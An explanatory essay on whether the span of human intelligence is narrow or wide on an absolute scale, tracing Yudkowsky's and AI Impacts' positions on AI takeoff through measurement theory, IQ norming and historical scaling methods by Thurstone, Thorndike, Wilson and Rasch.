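# Whether the range of human intelligence is narrow or wide on an absolute scale

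## The claim and the different things it can mean

The range of human intelligence is the span of mental ability from the least able people to the most able. It looks enormous when people are compared only with one another, since one person cannot follow a recipe and another founds a branch of physics. The dispute is about how much of an absolute scale humans take up. Such a scale would also include mice, chimpanzees, machines and minds that nobody has yet built. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American AI researcher who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom held that the whole human range is a very small part of the scale, and many readers inferred that AI would pass through it quickly. Katja Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, replied that people differ a great deal in what they can do, and that in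 several fields machines took decades to go from weak human performance to the best.

IQ scores don't help much here, because they describe only where a person stands among other people. An IQ is a score on a set of mental tests, adjusted so that the average person gets 100. The standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread, is 15 points on most IQ tests, and about two thirds of people score within one standard deviation of the average. Someone with an IQ of 145 is three standard deviations above average, but we can't infer from this whether that difference is large compared with the gap between a person and a chimpanzee.

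### The line from "village idiot" to "Einstein"

Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model* has three diagrams of the intelligence scale. The first shows the everyday view, a line with the "village idiot" at one end and "Einstein" at the other, used as informal labels for the low and high ends of the human range. Yudkowsky thought this view parochial because it came from dealing only with other humans. His own line has a mouse, a chimpanzee, the "village idiot" and "Einstein" bunched near the left, the last two nearly touching, and then continues to the right with nobody on it. The remaining diagram shows another view he rejected. Carl Shulman, another writer on the future of AI, had noticed that some academics who discussed enhanced humans seemed to space everyone evenly, so that the step from an average human to a college professor was as long as the step from a mouse to a chimpanzee.

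The essay's main argument for the bunching is anatomical. "Einstein" and the "village idiot" each have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and any genetic differences between them are "engine tweaks". The distance between them is "tiny, in the space of brain designs", and far smaller than the distance from the "village idiot" to a chimpanzee. Yudkowsky added that a chimpanzee couldn't tell the two humans apart.

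Yudkowsky (2006) had already given a biological argument for this in a draft of a book chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*. Suppose a complex organ needs ten genes to work, and each gene is present, independently, in half the population. The chance that an individual has all ten is 1 in 1,024. Natural selection can barely favour an organ that works in so few individuals, so complex machinery in a sexually reproducing species has to be nearly universal. Robins differ in how smooth their feathers are, but they all have wings. By the same reasoning, humans should share their mental machinery and differ only in its tuning.

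The draft applies this to the g factor, which summarises the positive correlations among people's scores on different mental tests. Yudkowsky likened differences in g to millimetre differences in height among giants. He used "general intelligence" to mean what separates humans from lizards, and wrote that the whole range from "village idiot" to "Einstein" fits into "a small dot on the range from amoeba to human".

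Not everyone who saw the picture found it obvious. At the 2006 Singularity Summit, a conference on the prospect of smarter-than-human machines, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter looked at the diagram and told Yudkowsky that it seemed wrong to him, and that "Einstein should be way off on the right." Yudkowsky was, by his own account, speechless. He put the disagreement down to a cultural gap. He had grown up on science fiction, and for him the right of the line belonged to things like a Jupiter Brain, a computer the size of a planet. (He conceded in the same essay that reasoning from fiction is a fallacy.)

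That answer may miss what Hofstadter meant. The essay reports his remark without giving any reasons for it. He may have thought that no mind could go far beyond Einstein's, in which case the possibility of planet-sized computers is a relevant reply. Or he may have thought that Einstein could do vastly more than an ordinary person. The reply doesn't address that claim, because Einstein could still be far above the "village idiot" even if a Jupiter Brain is possible.

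The forecast came in the published version of the chapter, in 2008. In a passage quoted in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024), Yudkowsky asked readers to imagine an "AI arrow" creeping up the scale of intelligence. The arrow passes the mouse and then the chimpanzee, while people keep calling AI dumb because it cannot speak fluently or write a scientific paper. Then the arrow crosses the whole human range in about a month. In his account, the jump looks sudden only because observers had mistaken the tiny human range for most of the scale.

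This was an illustration, not a dated prediction. Yudkowsky said he did not find the exact scenario plausible, because he did not expect a self-improving AI to advance slowly and steadily. Still, the month gives a fair idea of the speeds under discussion. In 2025 he conceded that he had been wrong about how long the crossing would take.

Bostrom adopted this picture in *Superintelligence* (2014), with a similar diagram. He wrote that a dumb person and a clever one may seem far apart to other humans, but that their minds are nearly indistinguishable on a less parochial view. His conclusion was more careful than Yudkowsky's figure of a month. He wrote that building a machine as smart as the "village idiot" will almost certainly be harder, and take longer, than improving that machine until it is much smarter than any human. This comparison doesn't specify how long either step would take. If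 reaching the low end of the human range took seventy years, taking another twenty to pass the high end would be consistent with Bostrom's claim, but would be 240 times as long as Yudkowsky's month.

### Four claims in one picture

Placing names along a single line can lead readers to treat every kind of distance as the same. For example, Scott Alexander's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) summarises Yudkowsky as saying that, on any objective measure, the gap between mice and chimpanzees is immense and the gap between an average person and Einstein is trivial. The measures it offers are the amount of evolutionary work, the number of neurons, differences in brain structure and performance on various tasks. These measures need not agree, since a change that took a million years to evolve might barely affect behaviour, or a small change might affect many behaviours.

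AI Impacts pulled two of the strands apart. In AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence*, performance means roughly where a mind falls on the intuitive spectrum that people have in view when they talk of "superhuman" or animal intelligence. Development effort means how hard it is to build a machine that reaches a given level. The group offered no formal unit for either, and proposed to measure effort by comparing milestones, for instance the work of getting from a mouse to a human against the work of getting from a rock to a mouse. With design and the space above humans added, the picture contains four claims:

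- Small design distance: the least and the most able people differ little in brain anatomy, genes or architecture.
- Small performance distance: they differ little in what they achieve on tasks.
- Small development effort: once engineers have a machine at the low end of the human range, it takes little more research, computing power and time to bring it to the high end.
- Much room above: minds far more capable than the best humans are possible.

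Any of these readings can be true while another is false. For example, runners have nearly identical bodies, but by AI Impacts' figures the fastest are twice as fast as mediocre runners over 100 metres and four times as fast over a mile. A small difference in design can therefore accompany a large difference in performance.

A small design distance can also take a huge development effort to cross. AI Impacts observed that a brain-dead person often has much the same cognitive architecture as a living one, but this does not mean that an engineer who had built the equivalent of a dead brain would be nearly finished. Similarly, the fact that breaking a random part usually makes a machine worse is not evidence that the machine was easy to design, or that adding a random part would improve it.

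The effort needed to close a gap in performance also need not match the size of the gap. A watch that drifts by a minute a day and one that drifts by three seconds a day differ by less than a tenth of one per cent in how long they measure a day to be. Closing that gap for clocks at sea took John Harrison some thirty years in the eighteenth century. Multiplication shows that a large gap can take little effort to close. *My Childhood Role Model* mentions how hard a human brain has to work to multiply two three-digit numbers without paper, and someone who could do it with thirty-digit numbers would be extraordinary. A programmer whose software handles three digits can extend it to thirty in an afternoon.

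There can be a great deal of room above people who differ widely. A car is faster than every human runner, for example, but some runners are still much faster than others. People can also perform almost equally well with no room above them. Almost any adult can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly, so the performance distance among them is close to nil, and no machine can improve on perfect play.

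Yudkowsky was aware of part of this. When readers argued in 2008 that a scale of design effort would look different from a scale of accomplishments, he agreed that the two were distinct in concept but doubted that they would diverge as much as his critics thought. He chose not to plot accomplishments because he wanted to plot whatever in a mind produces them. If Einstein were cloned, and one copy were locked in an asylum while the other did physics, one would be remembered as a genius and the other as a nobody, despite having the same brain. This is a reasonable point, and it means that a list of what famous people achieved cannot by itself refute the diagram. But it doesn't establish that whatever produces accomplishments is nearly equal at the two ends of the human range, and neither does the shared anatomy in the essay, as the runners show.

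The claim that there is room above human intelligence is the easiest of the four to defend. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) lists some of the constraints on a human brain, including its cell count, energy use, signal speed, memory and the reliability of its parts. Other possible minds, including artificial ones, need not share these limits, and machines already exceed people at particular tasks such as calculation. Yudkowsky wrote that human brains evolved for hunting and for arguing over the meat, and that for Einstein to do physics with one was like building the fastest car ever made out of jelly.

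Room above also matters for a less obvious reason, which is that "narrow" needs something to be narrow compared with. The 2006 draft compares the human range with everything from an amoeba upwards to humans. The 2008 line extends far past Einstein. AI Impacts compared the range only with the space below it, and expressly left aside how far the space above extends. Imagine a test on which a mouse scores 5, the "village idiot" 20, "Einstein" 100 and the best possible mind a million. The human range then covers 80 per cent of the distance from zero to "Einstein", and less than a hundredth of one per cent of the whole scale. Someone who calls it wide and someone who calls it narrow would be reading the same numbers. (The scores are invented, and whether any real scale could supply such numbers is a separate problem. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a 2026 paper, rejects even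 the assumption that one can rank all minds on a single line.)

Once the claims are separated, the two camps are closer than their diagrams suggest. AI Impacts accepted that human brains are extremely similar but denied that performance is therefore similar, and it judged the human range large relative to the space below it. It was more cautious about development effort than its reputation as the "wide" side implies. It wrote that without knowing where human variation comes from, one can conclude very little from that variation about the pace of AI. The main disagreement is over whether one can infer anything from a small design distance about the effort of building better machines.

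### What hangs on the answer

People who work on AI risk care about the width of the human range because it bears on takeoff, their name for the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. The width affects how long the world would have between AI that is useful and AI that outclasses everyone. AI Impacts' *Making or breaking a thinking machine* sets out the fast version in order to reject it: if the range is narrow, AI will cross it very quickly, without spending years at the level of a limited but employable worker, or of a competent one who is never promoted. If crossing the range takes a lot of development effort, AI would spend years at those levels. Employers and governments would live with middling systems for a while, and safety researchers could study their failures before anything more capable arrived.

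Forecasters have tried to quantify the slow version. World economic output now doubles about every 25 years. As Alexander explains in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano expects it to double within four years before it first doubles within one year. He reasons that whoever can build a remarkable thing could usually have built a slightly worse version a little earlier, and that version would already have been valuable.

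Crossing time is the calendar time AI takes to get from the low end of the human range to the high end. It depends on both the development effort required and how fast developers supply it, so a large, well-funded industry could cross a wide range faster than a poorly funded one crosses a narrow range. Not everyone who places humanity at a single point on a long scale expects a sudden jump. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), Toby Walsh placed humans at one point on a spectrum that runs from cockroach through mouse to human, and took this as a reason to doubt that human intelligence is a tipping point. He also asked whether AI has to exceed the average person or the smartest human ever before runaway growth begins. The distinction matters little if the two levels are separated by little development effort, but if they are separated by a lot, a forecast of "human-level AI" could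 refer to either of two events decades apart.

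## What a scale of intelligence must have before distances mean anything

Invented scores, such as 5 for a mouse and 100 for "Einstein", can only illustrate an argument. A real scale needs a procedure that produces its numbers, and the procedure limits what anyone can conclude from them. Some procedures establish only a ranking. A ranking can't show that the human range is narrow, because that claim compares one distance with another.

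### What different scales allow

The usual vocabulary for describing kinds of scale comes from a dispute over whether sensation can be measured. A committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science debated the question for seven years, and its 19 members ended about as divided as they began. Their test case was a loudness scale that the Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens had helped to devise. One member thought that a law relating the strength of a sensation to the strength of its cause was meaningless without an explanation of what it would mean to add sensations. Stevens responded in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), where he argued that there are several kinds of measurement. A scale's kind depends on how its numbers can be changed without making the scale unfit for its purpose.

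On a nominal scale the numbers are only labels, like those on football shirts, and any two can trade places. The other kinds allow progressively stronger claims:

| Scale | Example | Changes that leave it intact | What it would let someone claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Hardness of minerals | Any change that keeps the order | "Einstein" is above the "village idiot" |
| Interval | Temperature in Celsius | Multiplying by a positive constant, adding a constant | The gap between those two is smaller than the gap between the "village idiot" and a chimpanzee |
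| Ratio | Length, temperature in kelvin | Multiplying by a positive constant | "Einstein" is twice as intelligent as the "village idiot" |

Temperature shows why the last two differ. The step from 10°C to 20°C is as large as the step from 20°C to 30°C, and this remains true in Fahrenheit, where the three temperatures are 50, 68 and 86. But 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C. The ratio changes in Fahrenheit, where 68 is not twice 50, because the zero on both scales is a convention. Kelvin starts from absolute zero, so ratios between temperatures in kelvin are meaningful.

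Yudkowsky's line needs at least an interval scale because it shows one gap as much smaller than another. AI Impacts compared the human range with the space below it. An interval scale is also enough for that comparison if the space starts at a mouse, but if it starts at no intelligence, the comparison needs a ratio scale, which has a true zero.

Stevens listed scales of intelligence among his ordinal examples. He thought they were attempts to approximate interval scales, and that psychologists don't need to define zero intelligence. He reasoned that people usually have a large amount of whatever psychologists measure and differ only a little relative to that amount, as with everyday temperatures. (Between a freezing night and a 30°C afternoon, the temperature in kelvin rises by only 11 per cent.) This is very close to the narrow view, some sixty years before Yudkowsky drew his line. But Stevens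 made the remark in passing and gave no measurements to support it. By his own rules, an ordinal scale couldn't have provided them, because comparing the amount of something with its variation requires knowing where zero is.

People disagree about how strictly to apply these rules. Stevens himself did not want to ban psychologists from averaging ordinal scores, since the practice often led to fruitful results. He warned only that the answers are wrong to the extent that the steps on the scale are unequal. In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading* (1993), the statisticians Velleman and Wilkinson complained that people were still using his categories to guide the design of statistical software without addressing the classical criticisms. Their complaint is mostly about which calculations an analyst may run, so it offers little help with the human range, where the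 dispute is about the size of the steps.

The rules also don't show that psychologists can never do better than a ranking. *Representational Measurement Theory*, a handbook chapter on the mathematics of measurement, treats that conclusion as an error. According to the chapter, the classical models from physics were mostly unsuited to psychology, and researchers spent the fifty years after 1950 working out replacements. Whether a particular test measures distances depends on how it produces its scores.

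### How a test produces an IQ

A test-taker's raw score is something like the number of correct answers or the time taken to finish. For most psychological tests this number means little until someone compares it with the scores of other people. As Lenhard, Lenhard and Gary (2019), in *Continuous norming of psychometric tests*, explain, test developers therefore give the test to a large, representative sample and work out how common each raw score is. The usual conversion then goes as follows:

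1. Rank the raw scores of people of similar age.
2. Turn each rank into a percentile, the percentage of the group that scored lower.
3. Find the point on a normal curve (the familiar bell shape) that has this percentage of the area to its left.
4. Label the curve so that its middle is 100 and its standard deviation is 15.

Someone at the 50th percentile scores 100, someone at the 84th about 115, and someone at the 98th about 130. *Reliability and validity of the NeuroCognitive Performance Test, a web-based neuropsychological assessment* gives an example with five-year age groups and describes the same protocol used for the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, a widely used IQ test.

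The percentile step discards the distances between people. Suppose 1,000 people take a test and the best of them answers one more question than the runner-up. She gets an IQ of about 150. If she had answered ten times as many questions as the runner-up, she would still get about 150, because she would still have come first out of 1,000. The bell shape also comes from the conversion rather than from the people tested. The conversion would produce it from almost any set of raw scores, including one in which half the population was bunched near zero.

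Scoring by age removes even more information. Raw scores rise quickly through childhood, but an average eight-year-old and an average adult both have an IQ of 100. Lenhard and colleagues point out that the scores measure how exceptional a result is within an age group and leave out the growth between groups. Raw scores also rose across generations in most countries during the twentieth century, by the equivalent of about three IQ points a decade, but each new edition of a test resets the average to 100.

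Not all tests force the scores into a bell curve. *The GRoNC*, a 2025 set of guidelines for reporting test scores, distinguishes that kind of conversion from a linear one, which shifts and rescales the raw scores without changing the shape of their distribution. With a linear conversion, equal steps in IQ correspond to equal steps in raw score. But a raw score depends on which questions the developers included. Adding twenty very hard questions would spread out the ablest people, while adding twenty easy ones would widen the gaps at the bottom but not among the ablest, who would all get them right. So ten extra correct answers at the top of a test needn't represent the same increase in ability as ten at the bottom.

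Stevens seems to have doubted this too. A version of his 1959 table in *S. S. Stevens Revisited* lists raw scores as ordinal and "Standard scores(?)" as interval.

### The error of "1.6 times the median"

An IQ of 160 is not necessarily 60 per cent more of anything than an IQ of 100. In a discussion on LessWrong, an online forum that has hosted much of the debate about the human range, one participant asked how far the raw scores of exceptional people are from the median. Another replied that one could calculate this directly, and that a person four standard deviations above the median was 1.6 times as good, while a person two standard deviations below it was 0.7 times as good. The reply got these figures by dividing IQ scores of 160 (100 + 4 × 15) and 70 (100 − 2 × 15) by 100.

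The questioner objected that 15 points isn't a difference in raw scores. Test developers set the mean at 100 and the standard deviation at 15, and nobody knows what percentage difference in underlying ability 15 points represents. The person who had done the calculation agreed that this was "probably a big question mark".

The objection is right. The ratio changes with the scoring convention, even when the person and the test stay the same. *The GRoNC* lists several other conventions. T-scores have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, so the same exceptional person would score 90 and appear to be 1.8 times as good as the median. Wechsler's scaled scores for individual subtests have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 3, which would make the ratio 2.2. Z-scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so calculating the ratio would mean dividing 4 by 0.

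The mistake matters because an argument in the same discussion relies on it. According to that argument, the most able person alive should be about 6.4 standard deviations above average, and therefore only about twice as able as the average person. On an IQ scale, 6.4 standard deviations is 96 points, which gives a score of 196. But a score of 196 doesn't mean twice the ability of a score of 100, just as 20°C isn't twice as hot as 10°C. Correcting the mistake removes one reason for thinking the range is narrow, but doesn't show that it is wide.

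### The same four minds on two scales

We can rank a chimpanzee, a person at the low end of the human range, a median person and a person at the top from 1 to 4 in order of intelligence. If this order is all we know, any rule that preserves it gives an equally legitimate ordinal scale. Two examples, where r is the rank, are the compressed scale 10,000 − 10,000/10ʳ and the stretched scale 10ʳ.

| Mind | Rank | Compressed scale | Stretched scale |
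|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 1 | 9,000 | 10 |
| Low human | 2 | 9,900 | 100 |
| Median human | 3 | 9,990 | 1,000 |
| Top human | 4 | 9,999 | 10,000 |
| *Gap from chimpanzee to low human* | 1 | 900 | 90 |
| *Gap from low human to top human* | 2 | 99 | 9,900 |

On the compressed scale, the step from the chimpanzee to the low human is nine times the whole human range, and the median and top humans are very close together. A plot of these numbers would look something like Yudkowsky's diagram. On the stretched scale, the human range is 110 times as long as that step, and the top human is far to the right, where Hofstadter wanted him.

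The plain ranks depend on who else is in the line, so they aren't a neutral baseline that the other columns distort. Adding nine people between the low human and the median would increase the human range from 2 to 11 without making anyone smarter. Knowing the order more precisely wouldn't help us choose among the columns either, because both formulas preserve any order.

### One model in two notations

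People often reconcile the two camps by saying that Einstein was only slightly more intelligent than other people but that slight differences have enormous effects. One LessWrong post argued this for physics, claiming that Einstein contributed at least hundreds of times as much as an average physicist even though their brains were nearly alike. The argument is that the open problems in physics are the ones very able people have already failed to solve, so a slight difference in ability would separate someone who solves one after another from someone who solves none.

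A commenter replied that this explanation is equivalent to a vast gap in intelligence, because "small gap with steep returns" and "large gap with proportional returns" are the same model with different labels on the intelligence axis. Suppose that Einstein produced 1,000 times as much as an ordinary physicist. In one notation, the ordinary physicist has an intelligence of 100, Einstein has 103, and every extra point multiplies output by ten. In the other, the ordinary physicist has 1, Einstein has 1,000, and output is proportional to intelligence. Raising 10 to the power of the first number minus 100 gives the second. A machine at 104 in the first notation is at 10,000 in the second, and under either notation we would expect it to do ten times as much physics as Einstein. No study of physicists' output could tell us which notation is correct.

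The commenter compared this to general relativity, where a point can look like a singularity in one coordinate system and be smooth in another. On this view, even the qualitative conclusions Yudkowsky wanted to draw about minds far above the human range depend on the choice of scale.

I think the objection succeeds against any claim about "intelligence" with no further specification, but not against claims about cost. Suppose an engineer claims that each extra point of intelligence costs the same to add. In the notation with 100 and 103, going from Einstein to the machine would then cost a third as much as going from the ordinary physicist to Einstein. In the notation with 1 and 1,000, it would cost about nine times as much. The notations are therefore no longer equivalent once a point has a price, because they give incompatible predictions that somebody could check by building the machines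 and comparing what they cost.

A measure from outside the test therefore breaks the tie. Hours, money and units of output have true zeros, and they don't depend on how other people performed. Some ordinary tests also need no comparison group. Lenhard and colleagues give the example of a reading test that requires a child to read a text aloud within a set time and with no more than a set number of errors. The forum discussion *In your view, who would contribute more to science* is about whether 1,000 Einsteins would achieve more than 10,000 average scientists, which is also an attempt at such a measure. Anyone who considers the two groups equal values one Einstein at ten average scientists.

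According to a reply in that discussion, easy programming tasks are limited by typing speed and compile time, whereas hard theoretical work needs a rare combination of talent, knowledge, long effort and luck. The gap between the same two programmers will be modest on the easy tasks and possibly huge on the theoretical work. The gap found by such measures therefore depends heavily on which task is chosen.

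This influence can go in either direction. In the LessWrong discussion with the IQ calculation, one argument for a wide range was that a median person cannot invent general relativity or solve the most famous open problems in mathematics. A critic pointed out that this is circular, because those tasks are famous for being at or beyond the limit of what the ablest humans can do, so most people would fail at them however narrow the human range was. Another participant suspected that people look further apart on uniquely human activities, such as writing fiction, than on those they share with other animals, such as solving mazes. A scale based on completion time can't include chimpanzees for a task like writing a novel, because they never complete it.

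A scale also needs a rule for comparing distances. Suppose a chimpanzee completes 1 puzzle an hour, a low-scoring human 10 and a top-scoring human 100. By subtraction, the human range (90) is ten times as long as the step from the chimpanzee to the low-scoring human (9). By division, the two are equal, since each is a factor of ten. Stevens allowed both kinds of comparison on a ratio scale, and engineers use both for sound, which they measure in units of power or in decibels. Choosing between them requires a reason from outside the scale. A factory manager who wants more puzzles done would subtract, while someone who expects each tenfold improvement in a machine to take about the same amount of research would divide.

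(Psychometricians and chess federations have tried to get a unit out of the test results themselves, with methods such as Thurstone scaling, item response models and Elo ratings.)

### Whether all minds fit on one line

All of this assumes that intelligence can be ranked in a single order. Among humans, that assumption is fairly good. People who do well on vocabulary tests also tend to do well on puzzles and mental arithmetic, and the g factor is roughly the single weighted sum of test scores that best captures what they share. The essay *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* calls "general intelligence" a misnomer for g, because g reflects correlations among human abilities and doesn't imply that humans are good at everything.

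Correlations in one population need not hold in another. Tall people tend to have longer arms and legs than short people, so a single number for "size" describes human limbs fairly well. It would work poorly across species, because gibbons have very long arms and kangaroos have very long legs. Using g to compare humans and chimpanzees has the further problem that g reflects only abilities on which people differ. If every adult in a sample can follow a simple spoken sentence, a test of this gives them all the same mark and contributes nothing to g. Yet that ability may be a large part of the difference between those adults and a chimpanzee.

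In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and call it more general the wider the range of goals and environments. A mind can be good at one kind of goal and hopeless at another, so giving it a single score requires listing the kinds of task, weighting them, and choosing a formula to combine the results. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that any such set of choices is arbitrary. One set might score a system at 3.56, while another that is about as plausible would give it a very different score.

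They also think that the usual ways of measuring intelligence favour our own species. Humans can't detect electric fields in water or calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads, and we rarely count this against our intelligence. IQ tests don't solve the problem, since at best their scores correlate with one kind of wider ability "in one species". A language model's score above the human average therefore shows only that the model can do the test.

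Chilson and Schwitzgebel call the human pattern of strengths and weaknesses "familiar intelligence". They expect AI to have "strange intelligence", which would be superhuman at some tasks and poor at others that people find trivial. The uneven abilities of current language models fit this description. They accept that if intelligence lay on a single line, a machine that improved from below human level to above it would have to pass human level, as a climber heading for a summit passes the three-quarters mark. But they deny that intelligence has a well-defined summit or three-quarters mark. If they are right, the question of how long AI takes to cross the human range has a separate answer for each task.

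Some people have tried to support this conclusion with the "no free lunch" theorems, but as AISafety.info's *What are the no free lunch theorems* explains, these hold only when performance is averaged over all theoretically possible learning tasks. Over that entire set, no algorithm does better than any other. Being good at arithmetic gives an algorithm no advantage on average, because for every task in which correct sums help, there is a possible task in which they hurt. But the actual world contains many situations in which correct sums are useful and hardly any in which they are harmful.

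This suggests a better defence of a common order, which is that real tasks share subtasks. Running a business, planning an experiment and winning a war all require someone to predict what will happen, search through options and notice mistakes. A mind that improves at these will improve at many tasks together, so abilities should correlate to some extent across very different minds. The defence has limits, since playing Go and factoring large numbers have little in common beyond a need for computation. Chilson and Schwitzgebel could also reply that the subtasks that are common in a dolphin's life differ from those in a professor's. That reply seems weak to me for forecasts about AI, because they concern what machines will do in a human economy, where it's reasonable to give more weight to science and planning than to echolocation.

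Some researchers take a position between ranking all minds on a single line and not comparing them. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) describes a tradition, including work by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, that allows a machine to be radically unlike a human but still compares the two on dimensions such as reasoning, planning and learning. A mind that is better on every dimension ranks higher however the dimensions are weighted, so a rough order can be possible without agreement on the weights.

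However, scales that give the same order can still give different distances. Suppose there are just two tasks, both with meaningful units. A chimpanzee scores 1 and 9 on them, a low human scores 10 and 10, and a top human scores 11 and 100. Under any positive weights, the top human comes first, the low human second and the chimpanzee last. But the step from the chimpanzee to the low human is about nine times the human range if nearly all the weight is on the first task, and about one-ninetieth of it if nearly all the weight is on the second.

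## Proposed absolute scales and what each says about the human range

Psychologists wanted an absolute scale of intelligence long before AI researchers did, because they were trying to measure how children's intelligence grows, which age-adjusted IQ scores leave out. Later proposals came from test publishers, chess, theoretical computer science and AI evaluation. These proposals imply different widths for the human range, and chess ratings can be used to argue that it is either narrow or wide.

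### Thurstone's zero

In 1925, Thurstone's *A Method of Scaling Psychological and Educational Tests* put children of different ages on one scale, using the results of 3,000 London schoolchildren on the Binet test, an early intelligence test. Thurstone assumed that a question is equally hard whoever answers it, so questions given to two age groups can be used to place both on the same scale.

For example, 39.1 per cent of seven-year-olds and 68.2 per cent of eight-year-olds answered question 40 correctly. If ability follows a normal curve within each age group, the question lies 0.28 standard deviations (SD) above the seven-year-olds' average and 0.47 SD below the eight-year-olds' average. Both descriptions refer to the same point, which gives an equation:

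M₇ + 0.28σ₇ = M₈ − 0.47σ₈

When two age groups had answered dozens of the same questions, Thurstone could work out how far apart their averages were and which group varied more. He set the average of his youngest group, aged about three and a half, to 0 and its standard deviation (SD) to 1. The seven-year-olds then had an average of 4.06 and an SD of 1.33, and the eight-year-olds had an average of 4.88 and an SD of 1.50. The fourteen-year-olds' SD was nearly twice the youngest group's.

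The zero on this scale was arbitrary. In *The Absolute Zero in Intelligence Measurement* (1928), Thurstone claimed he could find a real one from the way children's scores vary. The spread of scores grows with the average, so he extrapolated back to the point where the spread would be zero. He reasoned that nobody can have less than no intelligence, so a group whose average is zero can't have any spread.

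The 1925 figures allow a rough version of the calculation. Between the youngest group and the eight-year-olds, the average rises by 4.88 units and the SD by 0.50. At that rate, the SD reaches zero about 9.8 units below the youngest group's average. With that point as zero intelligence, the average eight-year-old has 14.7 units, and one SD is about 10 per cent of that. If the SD rises in a straight line with the average, it is 10 per cent of the average at every age. A person 3 SD above the average, roughly the most able person in a thousand, would then have only 1.9 times as much intelligence as a person 3 SD below it.

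This makes the human range look very narrow, but the result depends heavily on which ages are used to draw the line. Drawing it through the seven- and eight-year-olds alone moves the zero to 2.6 units below the youngest group's average and raises the ratio from 1.9 to 4. Thurstone had more ages and more tests, which would make the line more reliable, but he still had to extend it well beyond the youngest children he had data for. It is also unclear why a point with no spread should be a point with no intelligence, since a trait can be nearly the same in everyone without being near zero, as the number of fingers is.

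The assumption of a normal curve matters even more. Thurstone tested it by plotting the positions of the shared questions for each pair of neighbouring ages. The points fell close to a straight line every time, with correlations above 0.97. This is good evidence that a single scale can make all the age groups look normal at once, but not that equal steps on that scale are equal amounts of intelligence. If the true amount doubled with every unit, the same children would still pass the same questions. But the ablest fourteen-year-old in a thousand would have a few thousand times as much intelligence as the least able, because about twelve units separate them.

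### Thorndike's levels

Thorndike, Bregman and colleagues built a rival scale at Columbia University in the same decade, described in *The Measurement of Intelligence*. They used tasks in sentence completion, arithmetic, vocabulary and following written directions, and sorted them into levels of difficulty from an absolute zero to about 45. They placed the zero partly by consensus and expected later researchers to locate it more accurately.

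Adults who performed like an average four-year-old on the Binet test reached a level of about 26, and adults who performed like a child of six and a half reached about 30. The top levels were designed to be hard enough to test university students. So even adults with severe intellectual disabilities were more than halfway from zero to the top of the scale.

Thorndike and colleagues also saw how the same people could look much further apart. They distinguished the "altitude" of an intellect, the hardest level it can manage, from its "area", the total number of tasks it can do. When they estimated area using 40 tasks at each level, the totals ran from 1,063 to 1,760, a ratio of about 1.7. But they didn't know how many tasks exist at each level. If hard tasks greatly outnumber easy ones, a small gain in altitude near the top brings a very large gain in area. They warned that a small increase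 in mental age at the upper end might similarly bring a very large increase in the share of life's intellectual tasks that a person could do.

### Childhood growth as a yardstick

A scale with no zero can still compare the human range with another distance, such as how much a person's intelligence increases while growing up. *A New Method for Representing Mental Growth* (Wilson, 1987) estimated this increase from the Louisville Twin Study, which tested more than 450 pairs of twins from infancy, many of them up to age fifteen.

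For each pair of neighbouring ages, Wilson looked for a raw score that was as unusually high for the younger group as it was unusually low for the older one. A score of 76 on an infant test put a six-month-old at the 90th percentile and a nine-month-old at the 10th. It was 0.99 SD above the six-month average and 1.44 SD below the nine-month average, so Wilson counted the gain over those three months as 2.43 SD. He then added up the gains from all the ages:

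| Age | Average growth since birth, in SD |
|---|---|
| 2 years | 19.5 |
| 5 years | 25.0 |
| 8 years | 27.7 |
| 15 years | 30.6 |
| 24 years | 31.1 |

Wilson put the adult range at 6 SD, from 3 SD below average to 3 SD above. That is about a fifth of the growth from birth to adulthood, which makes the human range look fairly narrow, but it is also as much as the average person gains between the ages of five and twenty-four. On this scale, an adult 3 SD below average is level with an average child of eight or nine, and an adult 3 SD above average is as far ahead of the average adult as the average adult is ahead of that child.

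Wilson's unit changes size. One SD on the infant test was 8.9 points at six months and 5.5 points at nine months, but he added the two together as if they were equal. Sixty years earlier, in *The Unit of Measurement in Education Scales*, Thurstone had objected to this kind of unit because a unit has to be constant and the spread within an age group varies.

The choice of unit can determine whether the range within an age group looks smaller or larger than the growth during childhood. In Wilson's data, children gained 8.4 SD between three and fourteen, more than the 6 SD between the top and bottom of an age group. On Thurstone's scale, children gained about 0.8 units between seven and eight. At that pace, they would be about 10 units above the youngest group by fourteen, less than the roughly 12 units between the most and least able fourteen-year-olds.

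Bayley (1949) wanted a test in absolute units that covered the whole period of growth, but thought it unlikely "from the very nature of the growth of intellectual abilities" that anyone could ever devise one. Her pessimism seems justified for the earliest years. A test for infants might check whether they turn towards a sound, while a test for adults might ask them to define a rare word. A chain of overlapping tests can connect these two tasks, but this doesn't mean that the tasks measure the same thing.

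### Rasch models and W scores

The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published a method in 1960 that doesn't need to assume a normal curve. It gives each person an ability, θ, and each question a difficulty, b, and puts both on the same line. The chance that the person solves the question is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

where e is about 2.718. If ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50 per cent. It rises to 73 per cent when the person is one unit above the question, 88 per cent at two units and 95 per cent at three. The unit is the logit. A person who is one logit more able than another has 2.7 times the odds of solving any given question, whether it is easy or hard.

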